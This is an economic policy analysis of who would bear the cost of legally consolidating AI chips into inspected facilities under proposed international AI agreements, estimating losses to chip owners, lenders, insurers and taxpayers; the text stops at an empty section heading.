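# Paying for Mandatory AI Chip Consolidation: Compensation, Stranded Assets and Who Bears the Loss

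## What consolidation would do to chips and their owners

AI chip consolidation is a legal duty to place AI chips above a set quantity in declared facilities open to inspection. So far it has only been proposed, including in several proposals for an international agreement on AI. The chips, or accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs. Training sets a model's internal numbers by processing very large amounts of data. Inference is running the finished model to answer users' requests. The same chip can usually do both, but the proposals restrict training much more tightly than inference.

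Two kinds of company own accelerators on a large scale. Hyperscalers are the few very large cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are smaller companies that mainly rent out accelerators, often bought with borrowed money. The sums involved are already large, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if past trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 will need 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and as much power as nine nuclear reactors supply.

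### Why some proposals want chips in monitored facilities

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest treaty text. The paper comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would postpone such AI, possibly for decades, by capping the computation used to train a model. Governments would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. That limit is slightly below what developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Inspectors would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

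A cap of this kind has to be verified. Chips are convenient to count because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialized ones, but inspectors cannot check the use of chips they have not found. Scher and colleagues doubt that voluntary declarations would be enough, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Security features inside the chips might one day allow remote monitoring, but Scher and colleagues estimate that robust versions are two to five years away. Until then, they see gathering the chips in known places as the only feasible option short of destroying them.

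Consolidation could become unnecessary within a few years, once remote monitoring works, while the cap on training remains in force. A company might then get its chips back on its own premises but still be unable to use them as planned.

### The terms for owners

The MIRI draft measures chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing capacity. Article V requires each member government to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in its jurisdiction and bring it into a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Very few individuals own that many, but the threshold is low for an organization, because three servers with eight H100s each in one building exceed it.

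Under the draft, chip ownership does not change. Large private data centers and their chips may stay where they are, provided that inspectors can monitor them. Smaller clusters may have to move into a larger data center, and their owners would go on using them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this too burdensome, since cloud customers already work this way. The comparison holds for daily use but is weaker on cost, because a cloud customer has not bought the machine. An owner whose chips were moved would have paid for the hardware and might then owe rent to whoever houses it, possibly a competitor.

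Even chips already in a large facility might have to move, because the draft's inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, could require a government to merge its chips into fewer facilities. The deadline is tight. Scher and colleagues accept that centralizing the chips could take longer than locating them, since the receiving sites may need new capacity. Chips without a place to go would presumably stand unused in the meantime.

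Several lesser duties could reduce a chip's resale price. Any transfer needs 14 days' notice and the inspectorate's approval. Sales to countries outside the agreement face a presumption of denial, which shrinks the pool of buyers. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, and the owner may not salvage parts without permission. But the coalition's Executive Council may also limit the number of new AI chips made each year, and the resulting scarcity could support the price of old ones.

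The other detailed proposal places fewer limits on how chips are used. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A* and published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario from a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who offer it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of its text, explains how it would work in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Under the plan, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace an estimated 98.5 percent of existing ones, and move them to licensed data centers, or "whitesites", which each side's auditors may inspect. Companies keep training and selling AI there, under a capability ceiling that both governments raise together.

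In a later essay, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), Alexander lists the duties that follow. Chip factories, chip buyers and data centers all register with the government and submit to inspection. Buyers need permission to resell. Data centers must be very secure against cyber-attack, and the chips eventually carry software that lets either government halt them. Although Alexander writes of relocating chips, the duty to register and pass a security inspection suggests that a sufficiently secure site could get a license where it stands, in which case its owner would face inspections but could keep the chips there.

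### Four fates of a chip

Four things can happen to an accelerator under these proposals, and they leave its owner in very different positions.

A chip *monitored in place* stays in the same building, with the same power supply and customers. The owner bears the cost of inspections and security, and loses some freedom to sell. Alexander guesses that such regulation would raise chip prices by "a few percent", though he adds that he does not know. His guess concerns registration and inspection, so it is little help in estimating the effect of a ceiling on what the chips may compute.

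A *relocated* chip still belongs to its owner, who uses it over a network. The losses are the cost of the move, the weeks without service, and the owner's sunk investment in the old site.

An *idled* chip is intact but switched off. Under Article VII of the MIRI draft, if inspectors cannot get sufficient assurance that hardware is not doing prohibited work, the operator must power it off, and inspectors verify that it stays off. In the Plan A scenario, too, as the *AI 2040 transparency plan* recounts, the governments ban compute-heavy AI research for about six months of 2029. A six-month ban only interrupts the use of the chips, but MIRI's researchers have a much longer halt in mind, and they say AI chips typically last only a few years. An owner who had to wait twenty years to switch the chips back on would have lost their financial value.

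The owner of a *destroyed* chip has at most a claim for payment. Neither proposal makes destruction the normal outcome. Scher and colleagues deliberately let existing chips survive so that people can keep using today's AI models, but they add that consolidation would make chips easier to disable if a member state kept violating the agreement. Plan A relies on a comparable threat between governments. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of such destruction. Owners have reason to share this objection, since a fully compliant company could lose its hardware in a dispute between two governments. Some risk of this kind may exist even without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to respond to a rival's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage.

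### Why limits on use cost more than the move

Where chips stay in private hands, most of the loss is likely to come from restrictions on their use, most clearly under the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak rate, would need two years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling. At the same efficiency, a site with 100,000 H100s would reach it in under three hours. A campus built to train the largest models would therefore have almost no lawful training work of that kind, apart from exceptions the inspectorate may grant for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Its owner would depend on inference with existing models, just as every other owner of a training campus turned to the same market.

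Inspectors could also slow the chips down. Article VII allows limits on the speed of connections between chips, the rate at which they calculate and the numerical precision they use. These limits are meant to make training impractical while leaving inference possible, since training needs much faster connections than inference does. A training cluster's costly networking would then lose much of its value, even with every chip still running.

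The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a policy research institute, modeled a 100-megawatt US data center and estimated that opening a year late would cost more than $500 million over the site's life, or more than 5 percent of its total value. If the loss grew evenly with time, a 120-day interruption would cost about 2 percent of the site's value. A shutdown that lasted beyond the chips' working life would cost nearly everything they could have earned. The comparison is rough because Carnegie modeled a late opening rather than a halt at a working site, but the gap between the two cases is wide. Switching the machines off would save little because, as IFP's *Special Compute Zones* points out, the cost of AI hardware, spread over its working life, vastly exceeds the cost of the electricity it uses.

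A small firm that used its cluster only for inference, however, might lose nothing beyond the cost of moving its chips, the hosting fees and the server room it abandoned.

The effect on chip owners is less certain under Plan A, because training continues and the ceiling rises. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, describe a slowdown in which economic growth would still roughly double every year. If something like that happened, a chip in a licensed site could become worth more than its owner paid. Companies might then lose more on their research than on their chips, because Plan A would oblige them to publish their findings. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by a staff member of the AI evaluation organization METR, describes the effect as "essentially wiping out their ludicrously valuable IP". A compensation scheme that counted only chips would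 not cover that loss.

### What the proposals offer owners

The MIRI draft contains very little about payment. In the notes to Article V, Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States might consolidate chips under the Takings Clause of the Constitution, which lets the government seize private property for public purposes if it pays appropriate compensation. They also concede that the agreement "would impose costs on industry and financial markets". But Articles V to VII, which govern the consolidation, production and use of chips, include no price, no payer and no procedure for owners to make a claim. The only funding covered in Article III is for the coalition's own budget, which the members of the Executive Council would provide.

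The suggestion also fits awkwardly with the rest of the draft, because it describes seizure, while the draft mostly leaves chips with their owners and restricts how the chips are used. An owner who keeps the hardware but loses its profitable use has a less obvious claim to compensation than one whose hardware the government has taken. By the reasoning above, most of the money at stake is in these less obvious claims.

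Alexander's account of Plan A's chip rules likewise includes no price, payer or procedure for compensating owners. Under the plan, countries that join later receive benefits that include data centers on their territory. Governments also auction permits for scarce automation capacity and, according to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, spend the proceeds on a dividend for citizens. As described, neither benefit goes to the companies whose chips the governments relocate.

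Over a decade, growth from AI may make up for chip owners' losses, and a defender of the plan might argue that they therefore need no special payment. Alexander makes a similar general argument that if AI is as transformative as he expects, "there's a massive surplus that can satisfy everyone". But this is less help to a neocloud with loan payments due during a six-month ban, since the surplus arrives later and may go to different companies.

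Both proposals also assume that private ownership survives. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted this, arguing that a government that believed in the danger would take over the AI companies. The reader added that it could draw on the Defense Production Act and past nationalizations. The state would then have to value whole businesses, not just their hardware.

Compensation comes up in a forum discussion of the same announcement, on a copy of the AI Futures Project's post. One commenter asked why the two governments should not go further and dismantle the chip supply chain by destroying a large share of existing GPUs, the factories that make them and the lithography machines inside. The commenter accepted that the stock market would crash and that it would be "expensive to compensate" the affected companies, but doubted that the financial loss would be more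 than twice that of Plan A, which would also end much of the growth that investors had already priced in.

One of the plan's authors replied that dismantling was plausibly as good as Plan A or better. He worried about security, however, because a secret project with 100,000 hidden GPUs would gain a larger advantage in a world that had given up its chips. He did not discuss compensation. Another participant challenged the estimate of the loss, arguing that a century's delay should cost investors far more than twice as much as a ten-year delay. The commenter partly agreed and revised the guess, saying the initial crash under Plan A might be 30 to 50 percent as large as under full dismantling, because investors would fear that a temporary shutdown might never end. That would make dismantling two to three times as costly.

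These numbers are guesses that aren't based on a model of asset prices. The reasoning still matters for anyone designing a scheme, because it implies that chip owners would lose money on the day of the announcement, before inspectors had visited any sites. The commenter regarded that crash and the accompanying industry outcry as one of the main political barriers to either plan. Nobody in the exchange estimated the compensation or proposed who should pay it.

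## Estimating the size of the loss

An estimate has to start with how many chips exist and what their owners paid for them. Epoch AI, a research institute, infers both from company accounts and analysts' reports. Its quarterly table covers early 2022 to late 2025 and totals about 20.7 million accelerators, for which buyers paid about $304 billion. It omits most of Nvidia's sales from the final quarter. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, roughly a tenth more computing power than the table contains. At the same average price, the full cost would be about $335 billion. Perhaps 16 million H100-equivalents were running by then, since chips take weeks or months to install.

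According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the true count for most chip types could be about 1.5 times higher or lower than estimated. The dollar estimates cover only the chips, not servers, networking or buildings.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter and Chinese companies just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which does not count smuggled chips. Companies also build abroad, so a country's share of capacity by location can differ from its companies' share by ownership. In May 2025 the United States hosted about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China hosted 15 percent, according to Epoch AI.

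Purchase cost does not measure these owners' holdings consistently. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and Epoch AI records only what Google pays its supply partners for them. TPUs therefore account for about 17 percent of the computing capacity in the sales table but only 7 percent of the cost. A scheme that refunded purchase prices would pay Google much less per unit of computing capacity than it would pay a company that bought from Nvidia.

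### Spending in 2025 and 2026

Much of the hardware at stake is too new to appear in those figures. In *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, Arnold (2026) expects the 14 largest listed data-center operators to make close to $750 billion in capital investments in 2026, up from a little under $450 billion in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment gives about $670 billion for the biggest US technology companies in 2026 and almost $1 trillion for data centers worldwide.

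Company totals are too broad for this purpose, since they can include ordinary cloud servers, offices and, at Amazon, warehouses. *AI Infrastructure Spending Holds Near $90 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026), from the market research firm IDC, gives a narrower figure. It forecasts $497 billion of spending on AI infrastructure, chiefly servers, in 2026. That may prove too high, because first-quarter spending was $89.7 billion, no more than in the quarter before, and the remaining three quarters would have to average about $136 billion to meet the forecast.

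Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a complete site costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else, including the building, electrical equipment, labor and land. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports estimates from the investment research firm Bernstein that generators and turbines make up about 6 percent of the total cost, transformers 5 percent and backup power supplies 4 percent. Applying those shares to Epoch's $44 billion gives about $6.6 billion for power equipment and leaves $7.4 billion for the rest of the site. This split is rough because Bernstein and Epoch start from different totals.

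### From spending to loss

What companies have spent is not what they would lose. The loss is the difference that the regime makes to the value of each asset, added up over all of them:

**Loss = Σ (value without the regime − value under the regime)**

An asset's value here is the income its owner can still expect from it, after running costs, plus what it will eventually sell for. Economists discount later income because a dollar in three years is worth less than a dollar now.

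The formula requires a forecast of what would have happened without the regime. Arnold mentions fears of an AI investment "bubble". If such a bubble burst before the regime began, chips would already have lost much of their value, and the regime would be responsible only for any further loss. But Epoch AI reports that hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30 percent in 2026, so some used chips may be worth more than their owners' accounts suggest.

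The estimates below are based on the regime taking effect at the start of 2027. The loss is past spending minus depreciation, the value that remains in permitted uses, and the value of reusable assets.

Chips lose value with age, with or without mandatory consolidation. The simplest way to account for this is to write off an equal part of the price each year, here over five years for hardware and twenty for buildings and power equipment. Other ways of valuing a used chip can give quite different answers. Chips seem to make up about two-thirds of hardware cost, judging by Epoch's prices and power figures, so the $335 billion of chips sold by the end of 2025 implies about $500 billion of hardware. Adding IDC's forecast for 2026 brings the total to about $1 trillion. If buyers spread their purchases evenly through each year, about $740 billion of that value would be left at the start of 2027.

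Epoch's ratio is $14 billion of buildings and power equipment for every $30 billion of hardware. At that ratio, buildings and power equipment add about $470 billion to the original cost and $440 billion to the value after depreciation. The whole stock would then have cost about $1.5 trillion and still be worth about $1.2 trillion.

Satellite evidence gives a similar total. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of server power, which would have cost about $690 billion to build at $44 billion per gigawatt. In September 2026, when the database had 86 sites, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. If the 99 sites hold 44 to 50 percent, the world's total capacity would have cost $1.4 trillion to $1.6 trillion. This agreement supports the estimate but does not settle it, because older chips and Google's TPUs do not cost the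 same per gigawatt as new Nvidia systems.

The estimate depends heavily on how long chips are assumed to last. Epoch AI calculates that a one-gigawatt data center costs about $13 billion a year if its computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. The remaining value of the world's hardware, estimated here at $740 billion, would be about $580 billion with a three-year life and about $815 billion with a seven-year life. The forecast of 2026 spending matters about as much. If spending stayed at its first-quarter level all year, the remaining value would be about $125 billion lower.

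Depreciation removes only a fifth of the total because the hardware is so new. Purchases made in 2026 account for half of the hardware's cost and 60 percent of its remaining value. The bill would be much larger if the regime began a year later and companies kept building at this rate.

The MIRI draft would allow inference but almost no large-scale training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, or 38 percent of the 16 million in operation. OpenAI split its capacity about equally between research and serving customers. If the other four did the same, research and training at these companies used about 19 percent of the world's capacity. The other 81 percent went to inference, advertising and recommendation systems, and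 many smaller uses, most of which the draft would probably still allow.

The share of the value that survives need not be 81 percent, because the displaced chips would compete for the remaining customers and push rents down. If each 1 percent fall in rents raises demand by *e* percent, rents would settle at about 0.81^(1/*e*) of their old level. They would fall by 19 percent if we assume *e* = 1, and by 34 percent if we assume *e* = 0.5. Demand would grow more slowly without better models, which would increase the loss, while a limit on new chip production would support rents and reduce it.

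An emptied building can house other computers, and its grid connection may be valuable to another user. The amount an owner recovers depends heavily on the site, so the estimates use a wide range.

### Estimates for the four fates

The low case resembles Plan A, where training continues, and the middle and high cases resemble the MIRI draft.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
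| Income lost to inspections and limits on use | 3% | 20% | 35% |
| Relocated chips: time without service | 1 month | 4 months | 12 months |
| Relocated chips: cost of the move, as a share of hardware value | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Idled chips: length of shutdown | 6 months | 2 years | Longer than the chips' working life |
| Share of its value that an emptied site keeps | 90% | 50% | 20% |

The shutdown in the low case is the six-month research ban in Plan A, and four months is the MIRI draft's deadline for consolidation. The other figures are judgments. Idle time is costly because chips keep aging while they earn nothing. The average chip in the stock would have about 3.7 years of its five-year life left, so four idle months would use up 9 percent of its remaining value. This share is larger than in the comparison with Carnegie's delayed data center because that comparison spread the loss over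 the life of an entire site.

Each loss estimate below assumes that the entire world stock, worth about $1.2 trillion, has the same outcome. The estimates are rounded to the nearest $10 billion.

| Fate of the whole stock | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored in place | $40bn | $240bn | $410bn |
| Relocated | $90bn | $460bn | $820bn |
| Idled | $140bn | $590bn | $1,090bn |
| Destroyed | $780bn | $960bn | $1,090bn |

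In the high case, idling chips costs their owners as much as destroying them, because the shutdown lasts longer than the chips' useful life. The estimate excludes hosting fees for relocated chips because one owner pays them to another, though they would still matter to the owner who pays.

Most capacity belongs to hyperscalers, and much of it is already in very large sites, so a plausible regime would leave most chips where they are. In the low case, if 95 percent of chips stay in place and 5 percent move, the total loss is about $40 billion. In the middle case, if 85 percent stay, 10 percent move and 5 percent stand idle, it is about $280 billion. A harsher regime, in which 60 percent stay, 20 percent move and 20 percent never run again, would cost about $630 billion under the high assumptions.

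The range of loss estimates is very wide, and more accurate chip counts would narrow it only a little. Most of the difference comes from what owners are allowed to do with their chips and how long any shutdown lasts. If an agreement left those terms vague, its negotiators could not estimate the cost to chip owners to within a factor of ten.

### A model campus

World totals say little about a single claim, so the same invented data center will serve for worked examples from here on. The *model campus* has:

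- 100,000 accelerators, bought two years ago for $4.0 billion
- a 150-megawatt building that cost $12 million per megawatt, or $1.8 billion
- $0.2 billion of grid upgrades
- a five-year chip loan of $3.0 billion, repaid in equal parts, with $1.8 billion left
- a customer contract with three years to run, which yields $1.2 billion a year after running costs but before loan payments

The owner has spent $6.0 billion. After two years of depreciation on the schedule above, the chips have a book value of $2.4 billion and the building and grid upgrades $1.8 billion, so the unrecovered investment is $4.2 billion.

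A valuation based on income starts with the contract, whose three payments total $3.6 billion but are worth about $3.0 billion today at a discount rate of 10 percent a year. When the contract ends, the chips will be five years old and, on these assumptions, worthless, while the building and grid upgrades should still be worth $1.5 billion, or $1.1 billion discounted to today. The total is $4.1 billion. The two methods nearly agree because of the numbers chosen for the example. A claimant who added the $4.2 billion of investment to the $3.0 billion from the contract would count the same value twice, because the owner recovers the investment through the contract.

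Under the middle assumptions and a starting value of $4.1 billion, monitoring in place would cost the owner about $0.8 billion if the customer could pay less once the limits on use applied. Relocation would cost $1.2 billion before hosting fees, and a two-year shutdown would cost $2.5 billion. If inspectors destroyed the chips, the owner would lose $3.2 billion and keep an empty site worth $0.9 billion. The loan affects only how the owner and the lender share these losses.

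### Lost profits and share prices

The estimates so far cover only existing equipment. Its owners also expect profits from equipment they have not yet bought, and a consolidation regime could eliminate those profits too.

Suppose the owner of the model campus plans to install new chips when the contract ends and expects to earn $0.5 billion a year for 15 years, beyond the cost of the new investment. At the same discount rate, that prospect is worth about $2.9 billion today. The owner would lose this future profit if the campus closed, but has not yet spent anything on the new chips. The $4.2 billion, by contrast, is sunk investment, money the owner has already spent and could not get back. Compensation schemes rarely cover lost future profit, partly because the estimate rests on the owner's own forecast.

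The line is harder to draw when existing equipment earns unusually high rents. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost about $7.5 billion at Epoch's listed price of $25,000 per H100. Although the rent also covers part of Colossus 2, and Epoch suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium, an owner in this position could lose far more in contracted income than it paid for its chips.

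For the industry as a whole, lost future profits would probably be larger than the loss on existing equipment. AI-related capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, and at that pace companies would spend as much in the next 18 months as they have spent on the entire stock so far. Investors who expect construction to continue have priced in profits from data centers that no one has started building. If an agreement stopped that construction, the companies' market value could fall by much more than the value of the chips that inspectors moved or switched off.

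A fall in share prices is a poor measure of what a scheme should pay. The fall already includes the expected loss on existing equipment, so paying for both would compensate shareholders twice. Share prices would also fall at companies that own few of the affected chips. Nvidia's shareholders, for example, could lose heavily because the company would sell fewer new chips, even if every chip it had already sold kept running.

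## Tracing the loss to those who bear it

The company that owns an AI chip may not bear the whole loss when the chip loses value. It may have borrowed to buy the chip, rented the building that houses it and sold its output years in advance, and those contracts determine who loses first.

The model campus is worth $4.1 billion and carries a loan of $1.8 billion, so the owner's stake is $2.3 billion. Under the middle assumptions, monitoring the chips in place costs $0.8 billion, all borne by the owner. A two-year shutdown costs $2.5 billion, which wipes out the owner's stake and leaves the lender $0.2 billion short. If inspectors destroy the chips, the loss is $3.2 billion and the lender's share rises to $0.9 billion, assuming its claim also covers the empty site. If the lender had a claim on the chips alone, it would lose the full $1.8 billion, and the owner would keep the site and lose $1.4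 billion. If the customer's contract required it to keep paying through a shutdown, the customer would bear most of the loss.

The table extends this reasoning to everyone with a stake in AI computing, before any compensation.

| Party | What it owns or can claim | What it loses first | Where it can pass the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker and its suppliers | Unsold chips, parts and orders | New sales | Suppliers, by canceling orders where contracts allow |
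| Hyperscaler | Chips, campuses and long leases | Income from restricted chips | Customers, through higher prices; otherwise its shareholders |
| Neocloud | Chips bought on credit, customer contracts | Rent from its largest customers | Lenders, by defaulting |
| Data-center landlord | Buildings and leases | Rent, if the tenant can leave | Its own lenders |
| AI developer | Models and rented capacity | Computing power for training | Its investors, or the cloud company if it stops paying |
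| Lender | Repayment, with chips or a site as collateral | The safety margin the collateral provides | A guarantor, or the investors in its fund |
| Bondholder | Fixed payments from a company or project | The bond's market price | A buyer, by selling before the price falls |
| Insurer, as an investor | Bonds and private loans that back its policies | Value of its riskiest loans | Its owners, then other insurers through guarantee funds |
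| Pension saver | Shares and loans held through a fund | Value of the shares | An employer or government that has promised a fixed pension |
| Taxpayer | Future tax on AI profits | Tax revenue | Later taxpayers, through public borrowing |

### Hyperscalers and neoclouds

When a hyperscaler bought its chips out of profits, its shareholders bear the loss, with no lender to share it. The company still has its other businesses, so it is unlikely to fail. According to Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's research blog, the major AI companies paid for their investment almost entirely out of profits until late 2025.

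The largest cloud companies now borrow much more. *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt*, a Chicago Booth article by Stefan Hepp, who teaches there, reports that capital spending at the five largest is on course to exceed the cash their operations bring in. By October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta had borrowed $214 billion that year, compared with $83 billion in all of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI industry's gigantic debts are making investors nervous* (2026).

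Neoclouds are far more fragile. According to the same article, two of the ten publicly traded neoclouds are profitable, and together the ten owe $100 billion, three times their annual revenue. At 10 percent interest, interest payments would take 30 percent of revenue before they repaid any principal. If limits on use cut revenue by 20 percent, as in the middle case, interest would take 37.5 percent of what remained. The ratio of debt to revenue makes neoclouds look somewhat weaker than they are, because part of the debt paid for equipment that has yet to earn anything.

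Many also depend on a few customers. In the prospectus for its 2025 share sale, CoreWeave disclosed that Microsoft had provided 62 percent of its 2024 revenue. It has since signed large contracts with OpenAI and Meta, but losing one such customer could still leave it unable to pay its lenders. A hyperscaler that lost a customer of the same size could use the chips for its own products.

Investors already doubt that CoreWeave will repay everything. Hindustan Times reports that by October 2026, the price of insurance against a CoreWeave default implied a more than 60 percent chance of default within five years, and one of the company's bonds had fallen 16 percent since July. Compensation could therefore go to the wrong people. If a scheme repaid the bond in full, investors who bought after the fall would profit, while those who sold to them at a loss would get nothing.

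### Obligations outside the balance sheet

Large technology companies have promised much more than they have borrowed. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve estimated that seven of them (Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle) had more than $3 trillion in obligations that they do not report as debt, according to UA.News' *US Federal Reserve finds over $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet AI obligations*. This includes more than $1 trillion for leases that they have signed but that have not begun. More than $2 trillion is for guaranteed payments and for residual value guarantees, under which a company must make up the difference if an asset is worth less than a stated sum. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) puts the leases slightly below $1 trillion in the second quarter. The seven companies' reported debt should pass $800 billion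 by the end of the year.

The leases are missing from balance sheets because US accounting rules record a lease only once the asset is ready for use, as Protos' *ECB finds $4.5 trillion in hidden AI debt* explains. The European Central Bank's higher total of $4.5 trillion covers the same seven companies plus Anthropic.

Both central banks added up promises, some of which are to pay for things that would remain useful under a consolidation regime, so neither total is an estimate of what the companies would lose. A guarantee reaches its maximum cost only if the asset becomes worthless. The Fed also did not adjust its figure for when payments fall due. Fifteen annual payments of $100 million add up to $1.5 billion, but if the first is three years away, they are worth about $0.63 billion today at a 10 percent discount rate.

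These promises still matter for compensation, because they can leave the loss with a company that doesn't own the hardware. Suppose a hyperscaler has leased a building that will open in 2028, and a new regime forbids it to install chips there. The company may owe 15 years of rent, even though it owns neither the building nor any affected chips. A scheme that paid a fixed sum per chip would give it nothing.

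Conversely, a strong company can bear losses on a weak company's project. *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability* (Richter, 2026) quotes a speech by Fed governor Michael Barr, who attributes a significant share of the $3 trillion to arrangements in which companies with strong credit support projects involving weaker ones. Legal ownership is therefore a poor guide to who bears a loss. Meta owns 20 percent of its $27 billion Hyperion data center and the investment firm Blue Owl owns 80 percent, according to *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (Shin). Bonds lasting about 24 years finance the site. How these parties would divide a loss depends on what Meta has promised as well as on their ownership shares.

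### Landlords and AI developers

A landlord with a firm lease keeps collecting rent even if its tenant's chips stand idle, so its risk comes when the lease ends. In IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *AI Data Center Boom Carries Huge Default and Demand Risks*, an analyst at the rating agency Moody's asks whether a landlord's debt will be repaid within the lease or depends on a renewal. If it depends on a renewal, a shutdown that outlasted the lease would leave the landlord with an empty building and its lender with an unpaid balance.

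AI developers often use chips they do not own. Chicago Booth reports that in June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a company to borrow $35 billion, buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. Apollo's financing arm owns the company, and Anthropic's lease payments service the debt. Broadcom, which makes the chips, has promised to cover the shortfall if they have to be sold for less than the outstanding debt.

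A rule that paid only the owner of each chip would send the money to Apollo's company, and probably on to its lenders. That could relieve Broadcom of its guarantee. Anthropic would lose the computing capacity and, depending on the terms of its lease, might still owe the lease payments.

### Lenders, insurers and savers

Hepp has estimated how much AI debt there is and who holds it, and puts the total at roughly $1.1 trillion. He counts about $520 billion of hyperscaler bonds, $250 billion of loans for data centers and other projects, and $60 billion of infrastructure and asset-backed securities. Specialist computing companies have borrowed another $35 billion against chips and other assets. The remaining $200 billion or so is private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than banks. That figure is his own estimate because the market discloses so little.

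He then tested a severe fall in confidence, in which AI-related shares lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion. Lenders and bondholders lose $60 billion to $140 billion, or about 1 percent as much. Private-credit funds take the first credit losses and pass them on to the pension plans, endowments and insurers that invest in them. Banks are better protected because their loans usually rank ahead of other claims.

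Hepp's scenario begins with a fall in share prices, and a data center with a financially sound tenant can keep paying its debts during such a fall. Consolidation could stop the chips from earning any revenue, so lenders might bear a larger part of the total loss than they would in that scenario. Most pension savers would probably still lose the most through ordinary shares in technology companies.

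Insurers may pass on some of their losses. Mint's opinion essay *Chaos ahead* points out that private-credit firms have been buying insurance companies, whose portfolios they can fill with their own loans. If such an insurer failed, healthy insurers might have to pay for its rescue through state guarantee funds. Social Europe's *After the AI Bubble Bursts*, a version of the same essay, explains that banks are also exposed indirectly because they lend to private-credit firms against those firms' loans. According to UA.News, the largest US banks have about $1 trillion at stake in technology companies, data-center developers, private credit and utilities. Asianet Newsable's *Fed's Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger 'Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales'* quotes Barr as "less concerned" about direct losses because debt still finances a limited part of the boom.

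Taxpayers bear part of the loss even without a compensation scheme. The US federal corporate tax rate is 21 percent, so the Treasury would lose about a fifth of any taxable profit that the regime eliminated. Governments may also have to support public pension funds, and electricity customers may pay for power lines built for a campus that closes. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, already suggested a federal "backstop" for AI infrastructure in November 2025, though she said later that day that OpenAI was not seeking one, according to the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*.

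### How losses spread between firms

Several lenders can depend on the same customer without knowing it. If a large AI developer stops paying two data centers, both have less cash to repay their loans, even though the loans look unrelated.

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh and Zijin Su studied these links in a November 2026 working paper. According to Market Business News, they mapped the financing obligations outstanding in mid-2026, including contracts that link payments across the industry. They found substantial equity cushions, so owners would absorb considerable losses before lenders lost anything. They then modeled an expansion in which debt covered nearly 60 percent of the cost.

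The more debt a site carries, the less value it can lose before its lender is at risk. A site with debt equal to 60 percent of its value can lose 40 percent, while the model campus can lose 56 percent. In the middle estimates for the world's chips and sites, relocation costs about 39 percent of their value and a two-year shutdown about 50 percent. At 60 percent debt, the lender would narrowly avoid a loss from relocation but would lose about a sixth of its loan in the shutdown.

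Van Nieuwerburgh and Su modeled a stress scenario in which AI brings only low productivity. They ran it with and without payment problems spreading between key firms. Removing these spillovers reduced private losses by roughly 30 percent.

This exercise tests a mechanism and does not forecast a crisis. It gives no probability for the low-productivity scenario, and the result depends on which contracts the model links. The 30 percent figure also can't be applied directly to consolidation, because a legal limit on training would hit some firms hard while leaving others with paying customers. The mechanism does have support from *The AI investment race*, a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, which also finds that one firm's failure can spread to others, especially in a concentrated network.

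Because these losses are linked, one compensation payment may prevent several of them. If a government paid a neocloud enough to keep repaying its loan, the lender would have no loss to claim, and compensating both in full would cover the same loss twice.

### Nvidia's loss on the H20

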